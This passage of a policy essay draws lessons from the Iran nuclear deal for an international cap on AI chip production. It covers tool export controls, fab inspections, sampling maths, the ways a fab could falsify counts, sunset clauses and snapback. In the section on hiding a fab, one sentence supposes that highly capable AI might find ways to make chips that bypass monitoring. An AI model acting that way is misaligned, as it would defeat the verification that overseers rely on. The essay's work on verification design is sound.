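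Parts are easier to move than complete tools. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that China could import a DUV machine in pieces, but they think assembling one would be so difficult that governments should control complete tools first and components later. That order makes more sense for keeping tools out of a country than for a cap, because a violator of a cap would already have the tools and would need only enough parts to keep them running. Light sources and optics should therefore be controlled from the first day.

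Refusals also encourage countries to make their own tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). But McGuire estimates that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably do no better than the 90-nanometer process, which dates from 2004. @lithos_graphein also rejects forecasts that China will have its own immersion machines by 2030, pointing out that even Nikon, whose machines are as good as ASML's, cannot get them into advanced fabs. On this view, the best way to hold back a Chinese rival is to keep selling China some ASML machines.

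This argument is persuasive for companies that choose the best tool available. But a government preparing to leave an agreement could order its fabs to use worse local tools, and a country under a cap would have spare engineers to improve them. Reliable access to parts and service would give companies less commercial reason to use local tools, but the government would still have a strategic reason to support them.

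The ceiling would therefore have to include tools that a country makes for itself, and the approval panel would need authority over their export. The Iran deal similarly required Iran to get the Joint Commission's approval before exporting enrichment equipment.

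## How would inspectors check the limits?

Controlling purchases is not enough when a country makes its own equipment, as Iran did with its centrifuges. The IAEA therefore tracked the centrifuges from the production of their first parts to their arrival in the enrichment hall, and tracked the uranium separately.

### From rotor tube to cascade

Centrifuge tracking started with two parts that are hard to make: the rotor tube, which spins, and the bellows, a flexible joint between sections of tube. Under paragraphs 79 and 80 of the annex that EEAS publishes, Iran had to declare all its tubes and bellows and report any change. Inspectors could count and number them all, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare the equipment that makes these parts: flow-forming machines, which stretch metal into thin tubes; filament-winding machines, which wind carbon fiber into tubes;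 and mandrels, the forms that shape the tubes. Inspectors could monitor this equipment continuously.

Paragraph 71 gave inspectors daily access to the buildings at Natanz. Paragraph 67 let them use electronic seals, which report their own status, and online enrichment monitors. The monitors measure gamma rays from uranium-235 as uranium gas flows through a pipe, so inspectors did not have to wait for a laboratory to analyze samples. Iran also agreed to issue long-term visas and to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors.

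Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only the procurement channel as a new method. The other methods were mostly standard nuclear inspection, done more often or at more kinds of site. But the checks overlapped, so inspectors had more than one chance to notice a secret plant. To run one, Iran would have needed both centrifuges missing from the parts count and uranium missing from the ore count.

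### Twenty-four days

Inspectors also needed a way into places that Iran had not declared. Paragraphs 75 to 78 set out the procedure.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | The IAEA tells Iran what concerns it and asks for an explanation, with no time limit |
| 0 | If the answer is unsatisfactory, the IAEA requests access in writing and gives its reasons |
| 0 to 14 | Iran can open the site or propose another way to settle the question |
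| 15 to 21 | If that fails, the Joint Commission's members consult, and can decide what Iran must do by consensus or with five of eight votes |
| 22 to 24 | Iran carries out the decision |

The United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU had five votes between them, so they could overrule Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left in 2018, the other four no longer had enough votes.

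Critics in Israel and the US Congress objected that Iran could use the 24 days to clean up a site. Iran might have had even longer, because the 24 days began only when inspectors requested access.

Defenders of the deal replied that uranium is very hard to clean up. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop, for months and renovated it in the meantime, but the IAEA still found particles of enriched uranium. Defenders also pointed out that the usual rules set no final deadline for settling a dispute over access. Those rules are in the Additional Protocol, a broader inspection agreement that Iran was also applying, which lets inspectors request access at 24 hours' notice. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two sites under the protocol, and Iran took about seven months to let it in.

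These answers are good where uranium is involved but weaker for work that leaves no uranium traces, such as making centrifuge parts or simulating a warhead. Baker sees no obvious equivalent of uranium particles for AI. A 24-day wait might still be short enough to catch a hidden fab, because its owner could hardly move out rows of lithography tools in that time without attracting attention. Photomasks and finished chips could be removed in an afternoon, so inspectors looking for those would need access within hours.

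The voting rule would matter just as much. Under Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites), and its proactive decisions require consensus. Read literally, this would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own sites. The Iran deal is a better model because it required only five of eight votes.

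### The record that cannot be rebuilt

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras at centrifuge workshops continued to run, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj damaged some of the cameras there, and the IAEA never recovered the recordings from one of them. A year later Iran removed 27 cameras from its nuclear sites, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

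Paragraph 67 of the deal provides for measuring devices to send their readings to an IAEA workspace inside each nuclear site, so the data could remain in Iran.

To work out how many centrifuges Iran might be hiding, inspectors would start with the number it had in February 2021, add those it has made since, and subtract those that have broken and those it can show them. They know the 2021 number and could count the machines Iran shows them, but they would depend mostly on Iran's own records for how many it has made and how many have broken. Purchases of carbon fiber and steel might narrow the range. A camera could have shown that a workshop stood idle, which no later visit can prove. The 2025 bombing also destroyed an unknown number of machines, and Reuters reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

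Even a small counting error would matter. Iran had nearly 13,355 advanced centrifuges in early 2025. If inspectors could reconstruct that total only to within 2%, about 267 machines would still be in doubt. At 6 SWU a year each, they would have almost a third of the enrichment capacity that the deal allowed at Natanz.

A fab agreement should therefore require instruments to send their readings out of the country every day, so that a government that expels inspectors cannot also withhold data already recorded. A gap in the record would do damage faster than it did in Iran, because one large fab could make processors for more than a million H100-equivalents in a month. But the damage would also fade, because chips made during the gap would wear out in three to six years, whereas Iran's IR-2m centrifuges still worked after five years in storage.

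### Counting wafers, masks and exposures

Baker describes three ways to make AI chips in secret. A fab could use its known machines to make more chips than it reports, hide extra machines on its premises, or operate without anyone knowing it exists. To catch underreporting, he suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on what the fab buys, and permanent monitoring of its exits. To find hidden machines, inspectors would search the fab and compare the building with its declared plans.

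The table adds more detail by analogy with the Iran deal's parts counts.

| Check | What it would miss | How a fab could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool serial numbers, compared with makers' sales records | Upgrades, and tools rebuilt from spare parts | Move a number plate to another tool |
| Exposure counts and tool logs | Which chip the tool printed | Alter the software, or log extra production as repeated exposures |
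| Production records for each batch | Batches that never enter the system | Keep a second set of books, or record good wafers as scrap |
| Wafer counts at the doors | Which chips are on the wafers | Use an unmonitored exit |
| Photomask counts | An AI design that shares a mask with a permitted one | Relabel masks or order duplicates |
| Electricity use | Which chips a working tool makes | Run some tools on a private generator |
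| Purchases of chemicals and blank wafers | Production from old stocks | Buy through another fab |
| Memory and packaging output | Accelerators that use ordinary memory | Get all the plants to report the same false figures |

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest the simpler check of estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography tools. This would expose only very large lies because, by the earlier estimate, one EUV tool can support between 190,000 and 1.75 million accelerators a year.

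Exposure counts are more precise. If a fab makes $w_i$ wafers of product $i$, each needing $e_i$ exposures, and repeats a share $r_i$ of them because of errors, its tools should record

$$E = \sum_i w_i\,e_i\,(1 + r_i).$$

A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV exposures each should record 600,000 exposures plus repeats. If it overstated its repeats by 18,000, or 3% of the 600,000, it could use those exposures to make 900 more wafers, enough for about 43,000 H100-equivalents a month. Inspectors could catch this by installing their own camera where wafers enter each tool, since a wafer returning for a repeat exposure would already have been recorded there.

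A fab could hide about as much by underreporting its yield. At the limit of 333,000 H100-equivalents a month, it would process about 7,000 AI wafers with 60 dies each. If 70% of the dies worked and the fab reported 60%, it would have 42,000 undeclared working dies a month, enough for about 48,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors should retest a sample of the "failed" dies and watch the fab destroy the rest.

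To find AI chips on wafers that supposedly carry something else, inspectors could take random samples. Baker gives a formula for the number of items they would have to examine:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1 - M/N)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of items, $M$ is the number that break the rules and $p$ is the desired chance of finding at least one. Suppose a fab with 30,000 wafers a month uses 208 of them for 10,000 illegal H100-equivalents. To have a 90% chance of catching it in the first month, inspectors would need to examine about 330 wafers. If they examined only 60 a month, they would have a 92% chance of catching it within six months, by which time it could have made 60,000 H100-equivalents. All the wafers in a box usually carry the same design, so each sample should come from a different box.

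Sampling works well against cheating on that scale, but it can't enforce the strictest limits that researchers have proposed. About 120 H100s could reach the lowest proposed limit on training runs in 100 days, and three wafers could hold that much computing power. To have a 90% chance of finding three wafers among 30,000, inspectors would have to examine more than half of them, so they would need an automatic check on every wafer.

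Electricity readings would be most useful for checking tools that are supposed to be off. An EUV tool uses roughly a megawatt, so a meter would quickly show if someone had restarted one.

The hardest check to fool would compare the records of different companies. If each accelerator uses $n$ dies, the number of good dies leaving the fab should be

$$G = nA + X + \Delta S,$$

where $A$ is the number of accelerators the packaging plant makes, $X$ is the number of dies destroyed and $\Delta S$ is the change in the stock of loose dies. The memory makers' deliveries should also match $A$. A false entry at TSMC in Taiwan would then need a matching one at SK Hynix in South Korea. In China, where one government has authority over the fabs, the memory makers and the packagers, officials could order them all to report the same false numbers. Inspectors there would have to rely more on their own counts.

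### How ready are these methods?

Two papers that share an author rate fab inspections differently. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible in less than a year. They give tracking of materials and parts a medium rating and a timescale of one to three years, partly because they doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give fab inspections only a medium rating for technological readiness, which on their scale means that real-world use would take significant effort. The medium rating for inspections seems more realistic for a cap, because inspectors would have to verify an exact quantity.

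Barnett and his coauthors give their highest rating to verifying that a fab has shut down, which governments could do with satellite images and electricity readings. They also propose a complete moratorium on new AI chips, and argue that rival countries could easily check it. A ban is easier to verify than a cap because inspectors need to show only that a fab is idle, whereas a cap requires most of the checks in the table. This advantage shrinks if the same fabs keep making phone chips.

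### Could a country hide a fab?

Scher and Thiergart think a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and the authors expect that tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines could prevent secret production for years, though they warn that highly capable AI might find new ways to make chips that bypass this monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier AI chips can't feasibly be made in secret today because the fabs are too large and complex. They expect this to change as the computing power needed for a violation falls, but argue that hidden data centers would become impossible to find before hidden fabs did.

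Their judgment concerns frontier chips, but a violator could use older ones. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, on Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometer chip that can be made without EUV. The table shows estimates of what a secret fab would have to make using either the V100's process or a 7-nanometer one like SMIC's. The estimates are based on 60 dies per wafer and the chips' 16-bit speeds.

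| | 7 nanometers, 20% yield | 12 nanometers, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable chip | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia V100 |
| Speed compared with an H100 | About a third | About an eighth |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Wafers for 120,000 H100-equivalents | 32,000 | 23,000 |
| Wafers for 120 H100-equivalents | 32 | 23 |
| Power for 120,000 H100-equivalents, chips alone | 150 megawatts | 280 megawatts |

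The older process gets more computing power from each wafer because many more of its chips work. Even the larger amount, enough for a 100-day run at the highest proposed limit, would take only about 1,900 wafers a month for a year. At 80 exposures per wafer, one immersion DUV tool running at its full specified speed could expose them all, as could three tools running at a third of that speed. The fab would still need many other machines, clean air, very pure water and a supply of fast memory, but it would be closer in size to a pilot line than to a TSMC plant.

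A secret fab looks more feasible than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, but their conclusion that data centers are the harder problem mostly holds. A data center for 120,000 H100-equivalents of V100s would need at least 280 megawatts, and satellites can reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. At the lowest limit, the chips would fit in a shipping container or two, and inspectors would probably find neither the fab nor the data center. But nobody would need to build a fab for 120 H100-equivalents while around a million remained unaccounted for, so secret production becomes a serious concern only after governments have found most of the existing chips.

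A violator might also hide the work in a legal fab. In a plant that makes 40,000 wafers of older chips a month, 1,900 secret wafers would be less than 5% of output. Iraq similarly ran part of its secret nuclear program before 1991 in buildings next to those the IAEA was inspecting. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would cover such plants, because it defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometers or better. Inspectors would then have far more than 20 fabs to visit.

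Inspectors would also need help from spies and insiders. By Baker's count, the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Its ordinary inspections did not provide the first lead in any of the four. For fabs, the best sources would probably be sales records from toolmakers and testimony from engineers.

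### Trade secrets

Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze legal and commercial barriers, but they acknowledge that these could become limiting before the technical ones. In a fab they probably would, because a chipmaker's advantage lies largely in its process recipes and yields, and it also holds its customers' designs. Paragraph 74 of the Iran deal asked the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and technological secrets, but Iran was not competing with the inspectors' home countries to sell centrifuges. TSMC would have good reason to worry that an inspector might later advise SMIC.

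Fabs already let some outsiders in. ASML's engineers service machines in competing chipmakers' fabs, under contracts that forbid them to share what they see. Inspectors could accept similar terms, but a chipmaker can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, and it would have much less recourse against a foreign government.

Arms control offers some ways to reveal less during inspections. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design, as Baker describes. Inspectors in a fab could similarly count sealed boxes of wafers as they entered and left, with screens and recipes covered. To check what was in the boxes, they could use a device that measured the dies, compared them with the declared product and displayed only "match" or "no match". Both sides would have to trust the device, so they could build several copies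 together, then let the inspectors choose one to use and another to take apart.

Tool logs contain the recipes, so the fab could keep them on site and send inspectors a digital fingerprint each day, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Inspectors could later ask to see the logs for a few randomly chosen days and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed them. A fingerprint would not show that a log was accurate to begin with, and it would be useless if the government refused to open the file. The basic counts should therefore leave the country every day, even if the detailed logs stay.

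Even basic counts can reveal a fab's yield, which anyone can calculate from the number of wafers started, the number of dies on each wafer and the number of good dies produced. Cryptographic methods let several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing each other the inputs. The fab, the memory maker and the packager could use one to show that their numbers balanced. But inspectors would still have to verify each company's input, because false figures could also balance. One solution is to give each stage its own inspectors and forbid the teams to share numbers.

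Iran agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries it had diplomatic relations with, which excluded Americans. A similar rule could keep Chinese inspectors out of TSMC's fabs and Americans out of SMIC's, but each government would then have to trust inspectors from third countries. Few people outside the chipmaking countries know a leading-edge fab well enough to notice something wrong, so the inspectorate would have to train many of its own staff.

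Daily visits to 20 fabs would add up to 7,300 inspections a year. The IAEA made about 2,900 worldwide in 2019, according to Baker. Inspectors who lived near each fab would be cheaper than visiting teams. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA started with research reactors in the 1960s and began searching for secret sites only in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's program. A chip agreement could likewise begin at the packaging plants, where inspectors can count finished accelerators without seeing how a fab makes the processors, but inspections would need to extend to the fabs in less than 30 years.

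## What happens when a cap expires or a party leaves?

Under the Iran deal, inspectors would have stayed for years after the limits they were checking had ended. Some of the deal's time periods began in October 2015, when governments formally adopted it, and others in January 2016, when the limits took effect. The table combines the annex with dates from Chin and Lincy.

| Date | Point in the deal | What would have changed |
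|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 8 years after adoption | EU lifts more sanctions; US president asks Congress to repeal those under waiver; Iran seeks to ratify the Additional Protocol |
| January 2024 | End of year 8 | Iran may make IR-6s and IR-8s without rotors |
| October 2025 | 10 years after adoption | UN resolution ends, along with the procurement channel and snapback |
| January 2026 | End of year 10 | Limit of 5,060 IR-1s ends; Iran may make complete advanced centrifuges and use other enrichment methods |
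| January 2031 | End of year 15 | Limits on the stockpile, enrichment level and sites end |
| January 2036 | End of year 20 | Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows ends |
| January 2041 | End of year 25 | Monitoring of uranium ore ends |

Some commitments were permanent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) lists as permanent Iran's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the IAEA's ordinary inspections, and its promise to send spent fuel from the Arak reactor abroad. The fact sheet gives the procurement channel's term as 25 years, but the term was only ten.

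### Iran's plan for years 11 to 13

Paragraphs 53 and 63 of the annex cover only the first stages of Iran's return to advanced centrifuges. After year 10 Iran could add rotors to the 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s it was allowed to make each year, keep the machines in monitored storage until it needed them, and start preparing Hall B at Natanz for the IR-8.

The later stages were in an unpublished long-term plan that Iran gave to the IAEA and the other parties. The Associated Press obtained it in July 2016. The following month, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quoted it section by section.

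During years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, depending on their measured performance. Iran could have 3,500 machines if each delivered 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each delivered 5 or more. Either way, total capacity would be about 12,500 SWU a year, and the parties would adjust the number of machines every eight months as new measurements came in. This is the closest thing in the deal to a cap on lithography tools that accounts for their performance.

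The formula allowed fewer machines as their performance rose, but never fewer than 2,500. A 6 SWU machine would therefore have raised the total to 15,000 SWU, which gave Iran a reason to make its machines spin faster. A chip agreement that adjusts for performance should have no such minimum.

The plan also included one cascade of up to 150 IR-6s and another of up to 84 IR-8s, which would have brought the total to 14,567 SWU a year, about three times the starting capacity. The institute divided the official breakout time of 12 months by three and got four months at the end of year 13. A year earlier it had estimated six months, and it acknowledged that simple scaling might give too short a time. In Sharp's model, the same increase in capacity cuts breakout time from 8.3 months to 3.4, a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the official 12 months by that factor gives about five months.

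The plan ended at year 13 and set no limit on IR-2ms or IR-4s after that. Chin and Lincy report that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, wanted a capacity of 190,000 SWU a year within 15 years. By their figure of 4,000 SWU per bomb, a plant that size could enrich enough uranium for a bomb about every eight days. Iran might never have built it, since the institute saw almost no hope of such a program paying for itself.

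### The argument over end dates

In *Iran's Nuclear Disarmament*, a report for the think tank FDD, Kittrie, Stricker and Ben Taleblu (2025) call the sunset clauses a central flaw. Iran could comply with the deal, keep its plants and engineers, and from January 2031 enrich as much uranium as it liked, even to weapons grade. They describe this as a complete end to restrictions, but they overlook the permanent commitments and the monitoring, some of which was due to last until 2036 and some until 2041. They are right that the limits on production would end, and inspectors watching a very large plant could give only a few days' warning.

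The best argument for end dates is that Iran would not have signed without them. The 2026 talks support this, because the United States moved from demanding permanent limits to negotiating over how long a halt would last. In February, American negotiators insisted on terms that never expired (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026, *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*). Iran refused permanent limits but offered to pause enrichment for some years. By April the United States was asking for a 20-year halt, The Jerusalem Post reported. In June President Trump suggested that 15 years would be enough, while Iran wanted a shorter halt (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

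The time gained was also valuable. If everyone had kept to the deal, Iran would now be near the end of year 11, with perhaps 7,300 SWU of capacity and at most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. By simple scaling, its breakout time would be about eight months. Kittrie and colleagues note that in October 2024 the CIA's director put the actual time at "a week or a little more".

### How the deal ended

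Iran mostly complied with the deal at first. In July 2017, Chin and Lincy found that it was largely keeping to the nuclear limits, although it had twice exceeded a 130-ton cap on heavy water. Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, points out that Trump's own director of national intelligence publicly judged Iran to be complying three months before the United States withdrew in May 2018.

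Iran waited a year after the United States left the deal, then dropped its commitments in steps about two months apart. It exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019, abandoned the research limits in September and broke the ban on uranium at Fordow in November. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers. Iran said it would reverse these steps if it got its sanctions relief back. It justified them partly by citing paragraph 26 of the deal's main text, which records Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

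By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons after further enrichment, according to Murphy's *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States soon joined the attack. They argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

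In August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Under the UN resolution, once a party complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Russia and China could not protect Iran, and the sanctions returned in September. The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost that right by leaving the deal.

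Snapback did not bring Iran back into compliance. Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran Nuclear Talks Stalled After Sanctions Reimposed* that talks stalled afterwards. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a 14-paragraph memorandum. It gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement and required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision.

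The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Fighting resumed at the end of June. Trump called the arrangement "over" on 7 July and Iran declared it "suspended" a week later, according to The Jerusalem Post. Acton had warned that the memorandum's vagueness would cause trouble. For example, it froze the "status quo" of Iran's nuclear program without defining the term. Even the promise on sanctions was unclear. American officials told reporters that the draft would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), but the text Washington released promised to "terminate" them.

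Iran and the United States were still far apart in November. Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reported that Tehran would discuss its new proposal only after Washington met seven demands. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing another outlet's unnamed sources, described a mediators' plan to restore the 3.67% limit on enrichment. A day later, Iran's security chief repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

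The IAEA also still cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

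### Bad design or broken promises?

Acton thinks the deal's design worked and the United States abandoned it. He credits its 159 pages of detail and contrasts the deal with the European agreements of 2003 and 2004, which each collapsed within about a year because the two sides had read a vague phrase differently.

Kittrie and colleagues blame the deal's design, arguing that permitted research and stored centrifuges let Iran rebuild quickly and that the other parties gave up their leverage by lifting sanctions early. In the report's foreword, FDD's chief executive, Mark Dubowitz, says most of Iran's expansion came after January 2021, when President Biden eased the pressure. The timing is broadly right, but Iran had announced three new IR-2m cascades in December 2020, before Biden took office. Iran was also free of the limits only because the deal had already broken down.

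The sunset clauses cannot have caused the collapse directly, because Iran broke the limits four and a half years before the first relaxation in January 2024. The institute had warned in 2016 that Iran's expansion plan could lead to war, possibly as soon as year 9. War broke out in year 10, but Iran had long since stopped following the plan. The clauses did damage the deal indirectly, because Trump gave them as a reason for leaving, so an expiry date can weaken support for an agreement long before it arrives.

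The deal's design had two other weaknesses. American sanctions relief depended on waivers that any president could stop signing, and the administration was not due to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions until October 2023. Snapback was due to expire in October 2025, three months before the limit on centrifuges and more than five years before the limit on uranium. European governments therefore had little time to negotiate after the June strikes before they lost the ability to use it.

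Better drafting could have made leaving the deal slower, with heavier consequences, but it could not have made an American president want to stay. This is a reason to give a chip agreement limits that would still provide some warning after a major government left.

### A fixed ceiling in a growing industry

Iran's permitted capacity stayed the same for ten years, and Iran lost little by it because it had few reactors to fuel. Demand for AI chips is growing fast, so a fixed ceiling would become much stricter over time. If uncapped output starts at $p_0$ and grows by a fraction $g$ each year, a ceiling $c$ is this share of it after $t$ years:

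$$\frac{c}{p_0\,(1+g)^t}.$$

The table uses the late-2025 rate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month as $p_0$. It compares a freeze at that rate with the ceiling of 333,000 used earlier.

| Growth of uncapped output | Freeze: after 5 years | Freeze: after 10 years | 333,000 ceiling: after 5 years | 333,000 ceiling: after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 27% | 7% | 6% | 1.6% |
| Doubling every two years | 18% | 3% | 4% | 0.7% |
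| Doubling every year | 3% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

The 30% rate is ASML's planned growth in EUV capacity for 2027, and it leaves out improvements in the chips themselves. Doubling every year is slower than the recent growth in the world's stock of AI chips, but shortages of electricity and money would probably stop it well before ten years. Even at 30% annual growth, a freeze would hold back almost three-quarters of potential output after five years. Chipmakers and their governments would then have much more to gain from ending the cap than when they accepted it.

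The danger would grow too, because better algorithms keep lowering the threshold. If the threshold fell by two-thirds every year, as assumed earlier, it would drop from 5 million H100-equivalents to about 20,000 in five years. The safe level would therefore fall while the pressure to raise the ceiling grew.

Chipmakers would also start preparing before the cap ended. A fab takes two to three years to build, so a company that expected a ten-year cap to lapse would start building in year 7 or 8 and could have a fully equipped plant by year 10. The Iran deal allowed something similar in years 9 and 10, when Iran could make every part of its new centrifuges except the rotors. A fab agreement should keep its limits on tool deliveries until the last day, even if it lets companies put up empty buildings earlier. Output would then take months or years to jump after the cap expired.

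### Ways to end a cap

Neither proposal for a production cap compares ways of ending one. The options differ most in what happens when governments cannot agree.

| Rule | Result of a deadlock | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Cap ends | Everyone prepares for the date |
| Vote to renew, by consensus | Cap ends | One government can end it for all |
| Vote to end, by consensus | Cap continues | One government can keep it forever |
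| Safety condition | Cap continues | Nobody has an agreed test |
| Gradual increase | Ceiling keeps rising | Each step shortens the warning |

A fixed expiry date is the easiest rule to accept, but it can end limits that both sides still want. The New START treaty on nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 and could not be extended again. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits if the United States did the same, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation urged Trump to accept. Governments can continue limits informally in this way, but either side can then stop without breaking a treaty.

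Snapback suggests a better voting rule. The Iran deal's negotiators knew that the Security Council might deadlock, so they arranged for sanctions to return if it did. A chip agreement could likewise keep the cap in force unless the parties agreed to lift it. If the United States and China each held a veto, as in the MIRI draft, neither could lift the cap without the other's consent. They might find this unacceptable, since a cap that one rival can prolong forever is close to the permanent limit that Iran refused.

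Tying expiry to safety best fits the purpose of the MIRI draft, which is to hold back superintelligent AI until developers can build it safely. The Iran deal had a similar condition, under which the second round of sanctions relief could come early if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The IAEA had an established procedure for reaching that conclusion. No institution has one for deciding that a more powerful AI system would be safe, and the officials in charge would face enormous pressure to say yes.

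Gradual increases would relieve some of the commercial pressure. But if the example ceiling of 333,000 H100-equivalents a month rose as fast as capacity in Iran's plan, nearly tripling in three years, the warning time would fall from a year to about four months. Governments could avoid this by tying increases to something inspectors can measure, such as how many missing chips have been secured. The example assumes that a million H100-equivalents are outside anyone's control. If governments found and secured all of them, they could raise the ceiling by a quarter, to 417,000 a month, and still have a year's warning. This would also give companies a commercial reason to help find the chips.

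The safest design would be a cap that lasts until the parties agree to end it, with increases earned in this way. If a party insists on an end date, the power to restore trade restrictions should last at least as long as the cap.

### Leaving early

A government can leave an agreement regardless of its expiry rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, while the Iran deal had no notice period. Requiring a year's notice in a chip agreement would be useful if a government left openly and let inspectors stay until the year was over, but it would not stop a government that wanted to restart its fabs at once. Keeping surplus chipmaking tools in another country would still delay that government.

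Other members would also need a way to respond quickly. A chip version of snapback could let any member start a 30-day countdown, after which sales of tools, upgrades and major parts to the violator would stop unless the members voted to continue them. These restrictions should take effect in stages, because the Iranian version restored every UN sanction at once and governments hesitated for years to use it.

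A country's gain from leaving would depend on how fast it could rebuild. In late 2025, Huawei shipped about 44,000 H100-equivalents a month, and all other makers together shipped about 1.46 million. If the agreement collapsed and both sides returned to those rates, the American-led side could make 4 million H100-equivalents in under three months. Huawei would need more than seven years, or almost two years if China's output had quadrupled since late 2025. China would therefore have more to fear from a collapse than the United States, at least in the early years.

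That advantage depends on American allies. If the United States left alone, it would have advanced fabs in Arizona but would still need ASML's machines from the Netherlands and most of its high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. If those governments stayed in the agreement, the United States would gain much less by leaving. China's supply chain is weaker, but more of it is inside China, so other governments would have less power to stop China from restarting production.

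The balance would also change over time. American companies start with most of the world's AI chips and could use them in the first years whether or not any fab restarted. After about six years, most of those chips would have worn out, and nearly all working chips would have been made under the cap. Each country's share of permitted production would then determine which country was ahead when the agreement ended.

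## Can terms set for one state bind the chip industries of several?

The analogy with the Iran deal is weakest here because the deal limited only one country. The countries negotiating with Iran kept their own enrichment plants and never had to divide production among themselves. A cap on AI chip fabrication would limit the countries that wrote it, along with private companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

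### Who is bound, and who enforces?

Iran ran its enrichment program through a state agency, so the government's agreement covered every declared centrifuge in the country. Hinderstein credits the coalition of other parties with having leverage over sanctions and trade, and with staying united when Iran tried to renegotiate terms during implementation.

Under a fab cap, the United States and China would be both the main enforcers and the main countries being restrained. Each could veto UN sanctions against itself, so the main penalty for cheating would be that the other stops trading with it or restarts its own fabs. This arrangement would be closer to American-Soviet arms control than to the Iran deal, and it would last only while each country values the other's restraint more than its own freedom from the cap.

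Scher and colleagues expect a US-Chinese coalition to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions as a last resort. This is plausible for countries without a chip industry. The Netherlands would be harder to recruit, since it is already considering countermeasures against a much narrower American bill. Taiwan would be harder still, because Beijing would object to its signing anything as a state. Taiwan would probably need a side arrangement like the one that already lets nuclear inspectors in.

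Private ownership also allows a form of cheating that the Iran deal did not have to address: a company could exceed its quota without its government's knowledge. But governments have more control over companies than over each other. They can fine companies, prosecute their managers and withdraw their licenses, and the Dutch government already decides which machines ASML may export. National regulators could look for cheating by companies while international inspectors looked for cheating by governments. Daley (2026) cautions in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, that although states would make the commitment, chipmakers, cloud providers and export-control agencies would carry out much of it, each with its own secrets and incentives.

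### What each side would get in return

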